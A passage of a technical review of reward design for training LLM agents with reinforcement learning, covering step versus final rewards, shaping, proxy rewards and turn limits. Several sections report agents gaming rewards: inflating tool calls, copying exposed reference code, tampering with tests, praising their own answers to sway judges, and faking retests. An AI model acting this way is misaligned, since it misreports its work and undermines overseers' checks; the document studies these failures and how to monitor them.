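They also construct a two-step problem with d unknown parameters, where learning takes about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards but requires a number that grows exponentially with d when only the total is given. Adding the two rewards hides a pattern that each would reveal by itself, so a final reward can be uninformative even when the task is short.

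These theorems describe how much information the data contain, but GRPO doesn't extract all of it. Plain GRPO doesn't check whether two attempts passed through the same state, although the proof relies on such overlaps. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision comes from limitations of the algorithms.

### Which estimates make sound step rewards

A designer can also estimate a step's value by letting some policy finish the task from that point. The Q-function, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. The value V(s) is the expected return before choosing the action. The advantage is the difference:

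A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, even a poor one, work as step rewards for training a new policy. Their expected sum over an attempt by the new policy equals its expected return minus the old policy's. The old policy's return is constant, so maximising the sum maximises the true return. Q-values lack this property, and in the paper's counterexample the policy that maximises them falls short of the best one by at least a third of the reward scale.

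For example, in one three-turn task, the old policy succeeds half the time overall. Route A leads to success 80 per cent of the time. Route B can succeed every time, but the old policy usually makes a mistake on the last turn.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, Q-values | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Route B with the right last turn, Q-values | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
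| Route A, advantages | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Route B with the right last turn, advantages | −0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Adding up the Q-values counts route A's good prospects three times, so route A scores higher even though it fails a fifth of the time. Adding up the advantages counts each change in prospects once. Step scores based on the share of continuations that succeed are estimates of Q-values, so a designer who wants to add them up should first subtract the previous state's score from each. Errors in the estimated advantages still matter, and the guaranteed limit on the resulting loss grows with the number of steps.

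### How evidence about an early step fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It groups detailed records into a few meaningful states, such as "on track" and "off track", and examines how many final outcomes an observer needs to tell whether a particular early step was sound.

Just after that step, the two possibilities lead to different distributions over states. Emadi measures the difference by the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (P − Q)² / Q over the states, and calls its initial value Δ². Each later step blurs the difference, because an agent that was off track may recover and one that was on track may go wrong. If every step preserves at most a fraction η of the divergence, then k steps later at most

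ηᵏ × Δ²

remains. Telling two distributions apart takes a number of samples inversely proportional to their divergence. Leaving aside a small correction for the permitted error rate, the observer therefore needs

n ≥ 1 / (ηᵏ × Δ²)

Solving for k gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the end at which n outcomes could reveal the effect of a step:

k ≤ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi applies this formula to a semiconductor process with 50 stages and 10,000 finished wafers, with Δ² = 0.2. The numerator is ln 2,000, or 7.60. With η = 0.85, the denominator is 0.163 and the horizon is about 47 steps, so the first few stages fall outside it. With η = 0.90, the denominator is 0.105 and the horizon is about 72 steps. Emadi concludes that testing the finished wafers is sufficient in the second case. This goes a little beyond the theorem, which shows that steps outside the horizon cannot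 be judged from these outcomes but does not guarantee that every step inside it can. In one of Emadi's simulations, the formula gave a horizon of 26 steps, but accuracy fell to chance at about 23.

### More attempts or a check along the way

The horizon grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts adds only about 4 steps when η = 0.85 and between 6 and 7 when η = 0.90.

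Emadi argues that attempts from one starting point help even less because their results are correlated. With W attempts and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the effective number of independent attempts is

W / (1 + (W − 1) × ρ)

Correlated attempts can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between attempts. At ρ = 0.2, 500 attempts are worth about 5 independent ones. On GSM8K's school word problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth 2.2.

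That cap probably doesn't fully apply to GRPO. Attempts sampled separately from the same policy are independent once the prompt is fixed. The measured correlation probably arises because some problems are easier than others, and GRPO removes that difference by subtracting each group's average. The logarithm remains, however, so even fully independent attempts cannot keep pace with a growing distance.

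An intermediate check works better because it is closer to the stages it judges. In the 50-stage example with η = 0.85, judging the first stage from the final result takes at least 17,000 samples. A check halfway through reduces this to about 290. Emadi shows that evenly spaced checks minimise the worst case if every step loses information at the same rate. If some steps lose more, the checks should be closer together around those steps. Both results support using a few well-placed checks rather than a reward at every turn, but the checks have to be accurate because a noisy check also loses information.

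### When mostly right means wrong

A designer who has step scores still needs to combine them. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the probability that all are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Emadi concludes that a sum of step scores is the wrong objective for a task that one error can ruin.

Raising the reliability of every step improves both the summed reward and the success rate, but the two can conflict when a policy can trade one for the other. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth one point if correct. One policy always gets 99 steps right and makes one fatal error, while another gets every step right in half its attempts and every step wrong in the rest. The first policy scores higher under a summed reward, averaging 99 points to the second's 50, although it never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time.

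Emadi's experiment offers only weak support. Of 50 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, eight had at least 80 per cent of their steps marked correct but ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the checker missed the error and marked every step correct. Only the other two could be cases in which correct steps outweighed a detected mistake.

Rewarding the product of the step scores matches the goal but is hard to learn from. At 95 per cent reliability over 100 steps, a small improvement in reliability changes the product only 0.006 times as much as it changes the sum. Emadi therefore proposes starting with the sum and gradually moving to the product as the policy improves. Any weakness in the scorer also affects the product, as the ungated runs in the VeriGate experiments showed.

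### Why the two theorems are compatible

Jia and colleagues assume that the coverage coefficient C stays bounded. Emadi says that it grows exponentially in long processes where any step may fail. In the opening example, if errors are permanent, the agent is still on track after 50 turns in only about 0.5 per cent of attempts. A perfect policy is always on track, so C is at least the reciprocal of that fraction, or about 194. After 20 turns, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 8. When C grows exponentially, the amount of data required by Jia and colleagues' bound does too, so the two results agree.

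This changes if the agent can get back on track. Suppose it switches between on track and off track with a 4 per cent chance per turn in either direction. At every turn, the chance that it is on track is at least half, so C stays near 2 however long the task is. But evidence about early steps still fades, with η = (1 − 2 × 0.04)², or about 0.85, so coverage alone can't reconcile the theorems in this case.

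The two theorems address different questions here. Emadi asks whether an observer can detect the effect of one step. Jia and colleagues ask for a policy whose total reward is close to the best, and such a policy can ignore a step that hardly affects the result. For the agent that recovers, being off track rather than on track 47 turns before the end changes the chance of success by only about 2 percentage points. An effect that small is hard to detect, but it also makes little difference to the total reward.

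A weak learning signal is a more serious problem when errors are permanent. A mistake on the first of 50 turns barely lowers the 90-per-cent agent's chance of success, because it would probably have failed later anyway. If the agent's reliability on the other turns rose to 99 per cent, the same mistake would take away a 61 per cent chance of success. The policy needs to learn to avoid the mistake, but early in training, avoiding it rarely leads to success.

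Emadi's lower bound also counts only final outcomes, while Jia and colleagues' conversion uses the states along the way as well. If many attempts reach the same page by different routes, their combined results show how promising that page is, and an earlier step can get credit for leading there. This works only if states recur. As Jia and colleagues note, if the state is the entire text so far, two attempts never share a state again once they differ by a word, and C becomes as large as the ratio for complete trajectories. A bounded C is plausible for language agents only if different transcripts can count as the same state.

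### Which assumption fits which setting

In single-turn tasks, the full text never repeats, so the coverage condition fails if every token counts as a step. Final answers have still proved informative. If each token preserved 90 per cent of the signal, with Δ² = 0.2, the critical horizon for R1-Zero's 5.3 million training responses would be about 130 tokens. The model's solutions were far longer, yet its accuracy rose sharply. Evidently, either most tokens preserve much more of the signal, or far fewer steps matter than there are tokens. Sampling new endings from partway through a solution can also improve coverage where data are scarce.

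Tool use usually fits Jia and colleagues' assumption better. Five calls at 90 per cent reliability all succeed 59 per cent of the time, so C need not exceed about 1.7 even if every error is fatal. In search, the agent can recover from most errors by trying another query, so a reliable check of the final answer should be enough to learn from. A tool that sends refunds is different because the agent may be unable to undo the call.

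Final rewards carry enough information in some multi-turn tasks but not in others. In ALFWorld, most states recur across attempts, so comparing final rewards can show which actions helped. A software agent can often undo an edit, but its transcripts and files seldom match exactly between attempts, so finding overlap depends on recognising equivalent states. Conversations with customers fit Emadi's account best, because the agent cannot take back a message. If such a task also includes a payment, a good place for an extra check is just before the agent sends the money, while it can still correct its mistakes.

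## When added rewards teach the wrong behaviour

An extra reward backfires when the agent can earn it more easily than it can do the task. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and every successful tool call is worth 0.1. An attempt with two calls and a correct answer scores 1.2, while one with fourteen calls and a wrong answer scores 1.4. If GRPO samples a group with two of each, the mean reward is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the attempts with wrong answers get an advantage of +1 and those with correct answers get −1.

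An agent could also earn 2.4 by making the fourteen calls and then answering correctly. Whether it learns to do this depends on whether the calls use up resources it needs to answer, such as turns or context space.

### A bonus for every useful call

In a Stanford student project, *Learning When to Use Tools*, Srinivasan isolated this effect in a toy environment. The agent is a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model. In each episode it gets an arithmetic task, a fact to look up, or a mixture of the two, and has up to ten steps to think, calculate, retrieve or answer. Without the right tool, it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time on easy tasks, 50 per cent on medium ones and 10 per cent on hard ones.

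Srinivasan compared three rewards. Each gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.01 per step. One also subtracts 0.05 per tool call. Another adds 0.1 for each call to a tool that suits the task and subtracts 0.05 for each call to one that doesn't.

| Reward | Calls per episode | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy minus 0.1 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome only | 1.32 | 99.7 | 0.865 |
| outcome with a charge per call | 1.00 | 98.5 | 0.885 |
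| outcome with a bonus per useful call | 8.09 | 98.0 | 0.171 |

A call could earn the bonus without producing anything new, so the agent repeated calls until it had almost run out of steps. Nine useful calls and a correct answer earned about 1.8, compared with 1.08 for one call and a correct answer. The agent still answered at the end because a correct answer earned as much reward as ten calls, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the problem.

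Too large a penalty on tool calls has the opposite effect. At 0.10 per call, the agent stopped using tools on easy tasks, where they helped least. At 1 per call, it never used them, and accuracy fell to 53.5 per cent. The 0.10 penalty gave the best result on the measure in the last column, as expected, since that measure also subtracts 0.1 per call. A designer who knows the actual cost of a call can set the penalty to match it.

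Language models can also learn to make too many tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with specialised tools. One of its rewards was recall, the share of reference calls that the model made with the right arguments, whether or not it went on to answer. The paper lists excessive calls and attempts that never finish among the failures it found across different reward designs. An F1 version of the reward discourages extra calls. *ASTRA* used an F1 reward, and found that recall alone led to a runaway number of turns.

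*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses a gentler correction, which applies a penalty only beyond an allowance that grows with the number of calls the task needs. For a four-call task, the penalty starts after six calls. Removing the penalty lowered scores by about 9 points across three benchmarks.

### Bonuses that cancel

A designer can reward progress without rewarding repetition by making the agent lose the bonus when it goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

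F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor.

Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal worth 100, with a reward of −1 for each move. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1. The pair earns 1, and the bicycle can repeat it for ever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, the move back also loses 3, and the pair earns −2, as it did without the bonus. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment whose designers rewarded an agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

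Over a whole attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Φ(first state) remains, and the agent can't change that. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential of a research agent is 0.1 for each required fact it has found. Finding three facts earns 0.3 in all, repeating a search earns nothing, and ending the attempt takes the 0.3 back.

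The theorem follows from this cancellation. Shaping lowers the value of a state by Φ(s) under every policy, so it doesn't change which of two policies is better. The shaped and original rewards therefore have the same optimal policies, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies.

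The guarantee concerns which policy is best and leaves open how quickly training finds it. That depends on the potential. The ideal choice is the optimal value function, which would turn each step's reward into the change in the agent's prospects, much like the advantages that Jia and colleagues recommend as step rewards. Subgoals can supply a rough substitute. In a grid game where the agent collects four flags in order and then goes to the goal, one potential in the slides is

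Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8.

Under plain GRPO, these bonuses neither help nor harm, because they cancel out. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 they receive the same total bonus, and subtracting the group average removes it. The bonuses can help only if the algorithm credits each turn with the rewards that follow it. Skipping the final deduction makes the totals differ between attempts, but it also lets the agent keep its credit for partial progress. The bonuses then become a graded outcome reward, and the theorem no longer applies.

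### A small bonus at full strength

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly a bonus that resembles potential-based shaping can fail. The agent plays ALFWorld and at each step predicts features of what it will observe next, such as its location. If Φₜ is the accuracy of its prediction at step t, between 0 and 1, the bonus is

0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

These bonuses add up to at most 0.1 per attempt, while success earns 10. Yet the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to about 1 per cent while its predictions became perfect, because the agent had drifted towards familiar, predictable situations. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to minimise surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

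The theorem requires each state to have a fixed potential. In Wang's design, the potential depends on the policy's own predictions, so the agent can raise it without getting closer to finishing the task. The design also doesn't cancel the last potential when the attempt ends. The added rewards total at most 0.1, so these flaws might have done little harm by themselves, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarged their effect.

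Suppose four attempts all fail and collect bonuses of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Making the bonuses ten times smaller shrinks their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. The effect was even larger in Wang's experiments, where some advantages reached 5 to 9 in size because the program normalised up to 200 individual steps together. Coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse.

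| Training | Success near the end (%) |
|---|---|
| ordinary GRPO, no bonus | 49.5 |
| GRPO with the bonus | 1.0 |
| the same, discarding groups in which every attempt fails | 39.6 |
| the bonus, without division by the standard deviation | 51.6 |
| no bonus, without division by the standard deviation | 52.6 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus still did not help. Most rows come from one training run, with 32 test episodes per check, so gaps of a few points mean little. The collapse is well established because it happened with three model sizes and three group sizes.

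Random bonuses with the same variance lowered success to 23.4 per cent but did not cause a complete collapse. Amplified noise is therefore harmful even when the agent has nothing to exploit, but a signal the agent can control is more harmful.

A learned potential needs similar care. MiRA, for example, rewards web agents for increases in a network's estimate of their progress. If the designer freezes the network after training, the theorem holds even if the estimates are poor, provided that the final potential is zero. If the network keeps changing and the program scores the two ends of a step with different versions, the terms no longer cancel. An agent could then earn a bonus by staying in the same state while the estimates drift upwards.

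### Proxy rewards for database repairs

Most added rewards don't cancel. In *BIRD-RL*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three added rewards on agents that repair faulty queries in SQL, the standard database language. The user supplies a query and describes what is wrong with the result. The agent investigates by running SQL on its own copy of the database, then submits a corrected query. It receives a graded outcome reward equal to the fraction of test cases that the submission passes.

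The researchers had already fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples and trained it to repair queries in a single response. For the final, interactive stage, they compared the test reward with three versions that add up to 0.2 when an attempt passes no tests:

- *Partial correctness* gives 0.1 if the query runs, plus 0.1 times the F1 overlap between its tables and columns and those of the reference query.
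- *Model judge* gives 0.2 × (a + b) / 15, where a is a score out of 5 for the investigation and b is a score out of 10 for the solution.
- *Rubric* gives 0.1 if the query runs, plus 0.1 times the share of known bugs that the agent identifies in its reasoning.

The table shows the percentage of the 500 issues solved. Management issues involve changing data or the structure of the database, and personalisation issues involve custom functions.

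| Reward in the final stage | Query issues | Management | Personalisation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stage skipped | 45.77 | 36.00 | 33.33 | 40.60 |
| tests only | 46.13 | 45.33 | 40.43 | 44.40 |
| tests and partial correctness | 45.77 | 41.33 | 37.59 | 42.80 |
| tests and model judge | 45.77 | 38.67 | 34.04 | 41.40 |
| tests and rubric | 45.42 | 40.00 | 36.17 | 42.00 |

Interactive training gained 3.8 points when the reward came from tests alone, but only 0.8 when the judge was added. Nearly all the losses were in the two categories where interaction had helped most.

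Qu and colleagues attribute the losses to reward hacking. They say the proxies steered the policy towards plausible-looking SQL or investigations that score well, instead of working repairs. They give no counts or examples for the individual proxies, but the formulas show how an agent could exploit them. A faulty query often runs without an error and names the right tables, so an agent could earn nearly 0.2 for partial correctness by resubmitting it unchanged. Under the rubric, an agent could earn the full 0.2 without fixing anything by listing every bug and submitting any query that runs. The judge could reward a methodical investigation that ends in a wrong repair.

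The proxies can still drive training, even though they apply only to failed attempts and so should not compete with a full repair, which earns 1. The researchers sampled only four attempts per issue, and when all four fail every test, the proxies determine the whole update. The bonus can also exceed the reward for partial progress. On any issue with more than five tests, an attempt that passes one test earns less than 0.2, so it can score below an attempt that passes none but does well on the proxies.

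The researchers kept the test reward and gave no rewards for individual steps, so that the agent could explore without a bias towards particular interactions. Their results support dropping these three proxies, though the differences are only 8 to 15 issues. They are weaker evidence about turn-level credit, because every version still gave the whole attempt a single score. The Agents-A1 team also reserved its process score for failed attempts and reported good results, but did not test that score separately. The effect of a proxy reward probably depends largely on whether a failed attempt can raise its proxy score without coming closer to success.

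### Avoiding tools to escape low scores

An added reward can also teach an agent to use tools too little. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 search attempts labelled by DeepSeek-R1 to score each tool call from 0 to 1. A call counted as good only if it was necessary and well made.

When the researchers first normalised all the call scores in a GRPO group together, the agent learned to make fewer calls. Later calls tended to score below the group average because earlier mistakes affected them. These low scores acted as penalties, which the agent could avoid by stopping early.

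In the following example, two attempts each make three calls:

| Call | Scores, A and B | Normalised together | Normalised turn by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 and 0.8 | +1.21 and +1.21 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | +0.30 and −0.60 | +1 and −1 |
| 3 | 0.4 and 0.2 | −0.60 and −1.51 | +1 and −1 |

Attempt A made the better third call, but joint normalisation still penalises it. Ma and colleagues' fix compares each call only with calls at the same turn in other attempts. With this fix, the average number of calls per question rose from 2.36 to 2.72, and accuracy rose from 41.18 to 42.47 per cent. The fix is less useful late in long attempts because there are fewer calls to compare. If only one attempt in the group reaches a fifth call, that call's score equals the average for the turn and has no effect.

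In the main results for a 3-billion-parameter agent, GRPO scored 42.33 per cent with a plain outcome reward and 43.49 per cent with call scores added, a modest gain.

In the same study, the agent also made too many calls when the labels covered the quality of each call but not whether it was necessary. A well-phrased but unnecessary search could earn the full score. The agent averaged 3.96 calls per question, with a limit of five, and its accuracy was 31.07 per cent, compared with 34.93 per cent when the labels covered both. These runs apparently used PPO, which added the scores without subtracting a group average, so every call brought a small positive reward. Whether a call score encourages too many calls or too few can therefore depend on how the algorithm centres it.

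### Passing the test without doing the work

Agents can also exploit a reward for the final result, which is a separate problem from the accidental verifier errors that occur in single-turn tasks. An agent can write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. If it has access to the files, it may be able to change the tests or find the solution.

*Maco-RL* (2026) rewarded coding agents for passing tests, but some agents found the reference code in the project's version history, leftover build folders or package caches. In one early run, agents copied exposed code in 12.33 per cent of all attempts on CodeWorld, a set of tasks about adding features to software, and in 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward, so training reinforced looking for the answer. The developers removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files against tampering.

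METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking during evaluation, according to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). The paper also cites research in which reward hacking during training with tools coincided with deception and sabotage-like actions under some conditions. The harm may therefore extend beyond the task on which the policy learned to cheat.

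Other evidence suggests that hacking can be rare. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a language model to check 2,300 successful attempts for edited tests, writes to the reward file and copying from the reference solution. The model flagged 17 of them, or 0.7 per cent. The experiment concerned a second model that helps an agent choose its actions, so the low rate doesn't show how common hacking would become if training reinforced successful hacks.

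A policy can also learn to exploit a model judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that learn to praise their own responses, which can raise a judge's score without improving the work. In *Maco-RL*, a judge that penalised invalid tool calls too lightly contributed to repeated collapses in training. The developers strengthened the execution checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt that made a malformed call, giving it a reward of zero. Training remained stable for the next 100 steps.

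An agent can also fake the behaviour that a judge rewards. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that looks for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, which the agent can satisfy by running the same test command several times. To discourage this, the method adds a rule-based score to each call, which is −1 for patterns such as consecutive repetition or commands that do nothing, and 0 otherwise. Because this score is never positive, the agent can't gain from it by making more calls. It also gives the agent less reason to avoid tools than Ma and colleagues' first version did, since an ordinary call carries no penalty.

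### What to monitor in each setting

| Setting | What the policy can exploit | Warning sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | gaps in the tests, or a judge's preferences | reward rises but accuracy on new checks doesn't | hidden tests or a different judge |
| Tool use | the number and form of calls | calls rise or fall without a matching change in accuracy | call counts, and a run without the call reward |
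| Multi-turn | files, stored solutions, or the appearance of progress | success by an unexpected route, or a high process score with little success | the full log, and the state before and after |

In a single-turn task, the policy can influence the score only through its response. A designer can save the response and rescore it with new tests, which will usually expose a program that memorised the old ones. Self-praise is also fairly easy to find. In the rubric study, an investigating agent could identify it once it had enough tool calls to compare responses from early, middle and late in training.

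For tool use, the designer needs to track the number of tool calls and accuracy together, since an agent like Srinivasan's can make unnecessary calls and still be accurate. A fall in calls can be a good sign, since a better agent may need fewer of them.

Hidden tests are much weaker protection in multi-turn tasks, because code copied from a reference solution is correct and will pass new tests too. The evidence of copying is in the commands the agent ran, so a person or a model has to read a long log to find it. When hacking is rare, a model doing this must very rarely flag honest attempts. If the model that checked the 2,300 attempts had wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest ones, it would have produced about 23 false alarms, more than the 17 cases it reported. The number of hacks it missed is harder to estimate.

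Training statistics can show that a collapse is coming before anyone reads the logs. Wang's warning rule looks for less randomness in the agent's choices, almost perfect predictions, and attempts that run close to the maximum length. It detected three further collapses 13 to 73 training steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Early warning matters because Wang found no way to rescue a policy after it had collapsed. In one run, 70 steps after the collapse, Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, but the success rate stayed at zero.

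## What training on final success improves and what it leaves unimproved

A reward for final success gives the same score to an agent that makes no mistakes and to one that makes five and repairs them all. Training can therefore raise the success rate by leading the agent to make fewer mistakes or to repair more of them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tried to find out which happens.

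*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced its main measure, Pass@(K, T), as the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each has at most T turns. Increasing K gives the agent more fresh attempts, while increasing T gives it more turns to recover within an attempt. If an agent succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts of up to T turns, Pass@(1, T) is 0.10 and Pass@(8, T) is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57.

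The researchers used four tasks:

| Task | What the agent does in a turn | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | moves one square across a map towards a goal | 70 |
| DeepCoder-MT | submits a complete program and sees the test results | 10 |
| BFCL | calls tools and reads the results | 24 |
| InterCode-SQL | submits a database query and sees the result | 10 |

They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO and a reward for final success. The prompt told the model how many turns it had left. For the larger model, the percentage of tasks solved within eight attempts changed as follows:

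| Task | 25% of the turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0 → 31.9 | 49.5 → 58.8 | 52.7 → 68.5 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 → 31.5 | 51.6 → 54.5 | 54.6 → 60.8 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
| BFCL | 4.8 → 3.8 | 23.2 → 27.5 | 29.4 → 39.0 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8 → 27.0 | 34.9 → 40.5 | 37.6 → 45.7 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

With a quarter of the turns, training made the model worse on every task. Some FrozenLake goals are too far away to reach in so few moves, but that can't explain the result on DeepCoder-MT, where a single good submission is enough and the loss was largest. Less varied attempts might explain part of the losses. The scores count a success in any of eight attempts, so a trained model whose attempts were more alike would score lower even if each attempt were as likely to succeed as before.

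### Better moves after a mistake

To separate these explanations, Zhu and colleagues compared single actions. They took states from the middle of attempts, half from each model, and had both models write 16 possible next actions for each state. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each action by the share of tests its program passed. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of every move by working backwards from the goal, with a discount of 0.95 per move, so a move that makes the route two squares longer loses about 10 per cent of its value.

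They then repeated the comparison just after an error. For FrozenLake they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and for DeepCoder-MT they had a small model damage the program.

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose better, ordinary states | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model chose better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Untrained model went on to succeed after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
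| Trained model went on to succeed after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The researchers call these artificial errors proxies, but a test with real errors gave consistent results. Starting from 191 BFCL attempts that had just produced a faulty tool call, the trained model corrected the call on its next action 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27.2 per cent for the untrained model.

As training on DeepCoder-MT progressed, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. The researchers measured action quality on a fixed set of states from the untrained model's attempts, so some of the decline may come from states the trained model rarely reaches. The balanced comparison above doesn't have this weakness, and there the trained model's average action quality was also no better and, if anything, slightly worse.

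A likely reason is that the reward gave the model no incentive to act well early. In DeepCoder-MT, a rough first draft uses one of ten turns and returns test results that help with the second draft. In FrozenLake, a detour lowers a move's calculated value but not the reward, as long as the agent reaches the goal within 70 moves. The trained models trailed at the start of an attempt and led towards the end, which fits this explanation.

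A final reward doesn't always make agents slower. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks passed, or zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before. Success on the DeepSWE benchmark rose from 31.0 to 43.4 per cent, and the median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98. Most of the untrained model's failures were near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86 per cent of the target tests. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks.

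Unlike in DeepCoder-MT, the tests for the requested changes stayed hidden, so the agent had to check its own work instead of submitting a draft to see what failed. This difference may matter a good deal. The model was also far larger, and the team didn't test it with fewer turns.

### What step-level signals changed

If the final reward leaves out the quality of individual actions, the designer could add it. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues rewarded each move with its exact value, and the trained model's advantage then held up much better under tight limits. They also tried two methods that need no extra scorer: GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, and PPO with a critic. The 8-billion-parameter model solved these percentages of tasks within eight attempts:

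| Training | FrozenLake, 25% of turns | FrozenLake, all turns | BFCL, 25% of turns | BFCL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.0 | 58.5 | 4.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 31.9 | 78.0 | 3.8 | 45.0 |
| GiGPO | 34.6 | 71.5 | 5.6 | 43.5 |
| PPO | 40.4 | 85.0 | 7.0 | 48.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, GiGPO's gain over GRPO on FrozenLake was clearer with the smaller model, at 38.4 against 28.7 per cent. At the full turn limit, GiGPO led by 76.5 to 72.4 per cent with the smaller model but trailed by 6.5 points with the larger one. With one figure per setting, it's hard to say whether model size or chance caused the reversal.

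FrozenLake suits GiGPO because the agent keeps returning to the same squares, and the method's discount favours shorter routes. Programs seldom recur exactly, and on DeepCoder-MT the larger model scored 58.7 per cent with GiGPO at the full limit, compared with 66.5 with GRPO. On BFCL, both methods stayed within about three points of GRPO under the tight limit. Nobody can calculate the exact value of a tool call on BFCL, and the researchers found that even GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings of each action from 0 to 10 were not a dependable substitute.

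### Varying the turn limit

Zhu and colleagues therefore propose BudgetMix, which needs no step scores. It keeps the reward for final success but varies the number of turns allowed. For each group of attempts, the program randomly picks one of ten limits, from 10 to 100 per cent of the maximum, and includes it in the prompt. An attempt that runs out of turns gets zero reward.

The reward amounts stay the same, but speed now affects how often the agent receives them. In FrozenLake, the ten limits are the multiples of 7 from 7 to 70. A route of 20 moves fits within eight of them and earns 0.8 on average, while a route of 40 moves fits within five and earns 0.5. Under ordinary training, both earn 1. Because the agent knows its limit, it can also learn to explore when it has time and to be direct when it doesn't. A fixed penalty per turn would not teach this so easily.

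Averaged over the four tasks, both model sizes and three algorithms, BudgetMix raised success rates above those from ordinary training by 7.5 percentage points when agents were allowed a quarter of the full turn limit, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and 1.3 with the full limit. The largest gains came on DeepCoder-MT, where the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 45.5 per cent with BudgetMix under the tightest limit, compared with 31.5 per cent after ordinary training and 42.8 per cent before any training. Action quality held steady or improved slightly during training.

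Some of this gain may come from familiarity with smaller limits. Ordinary training uses the same maximum in every prompt, so it doesn't teach the model what a smaller one requires. A BudgetMix run that hid the limit from the model would show how much of the gain comes from this familiarity. BudgetMix also wastes some attempts, since every attempt in a group fails when the goal is 12 squares away and the limit is 7.

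### Does training extend what a model can solve?

At the full turn limit, the models Zhu and colleagues trained outperformed the untrained ones at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. On single-turn tasks, by contrast, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but that the models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, success with a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while success within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already find. They found that learning from a stronger model's solutions did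 extend the range of problems a model could solve, and suggested that multi-turn interaction might do so too.

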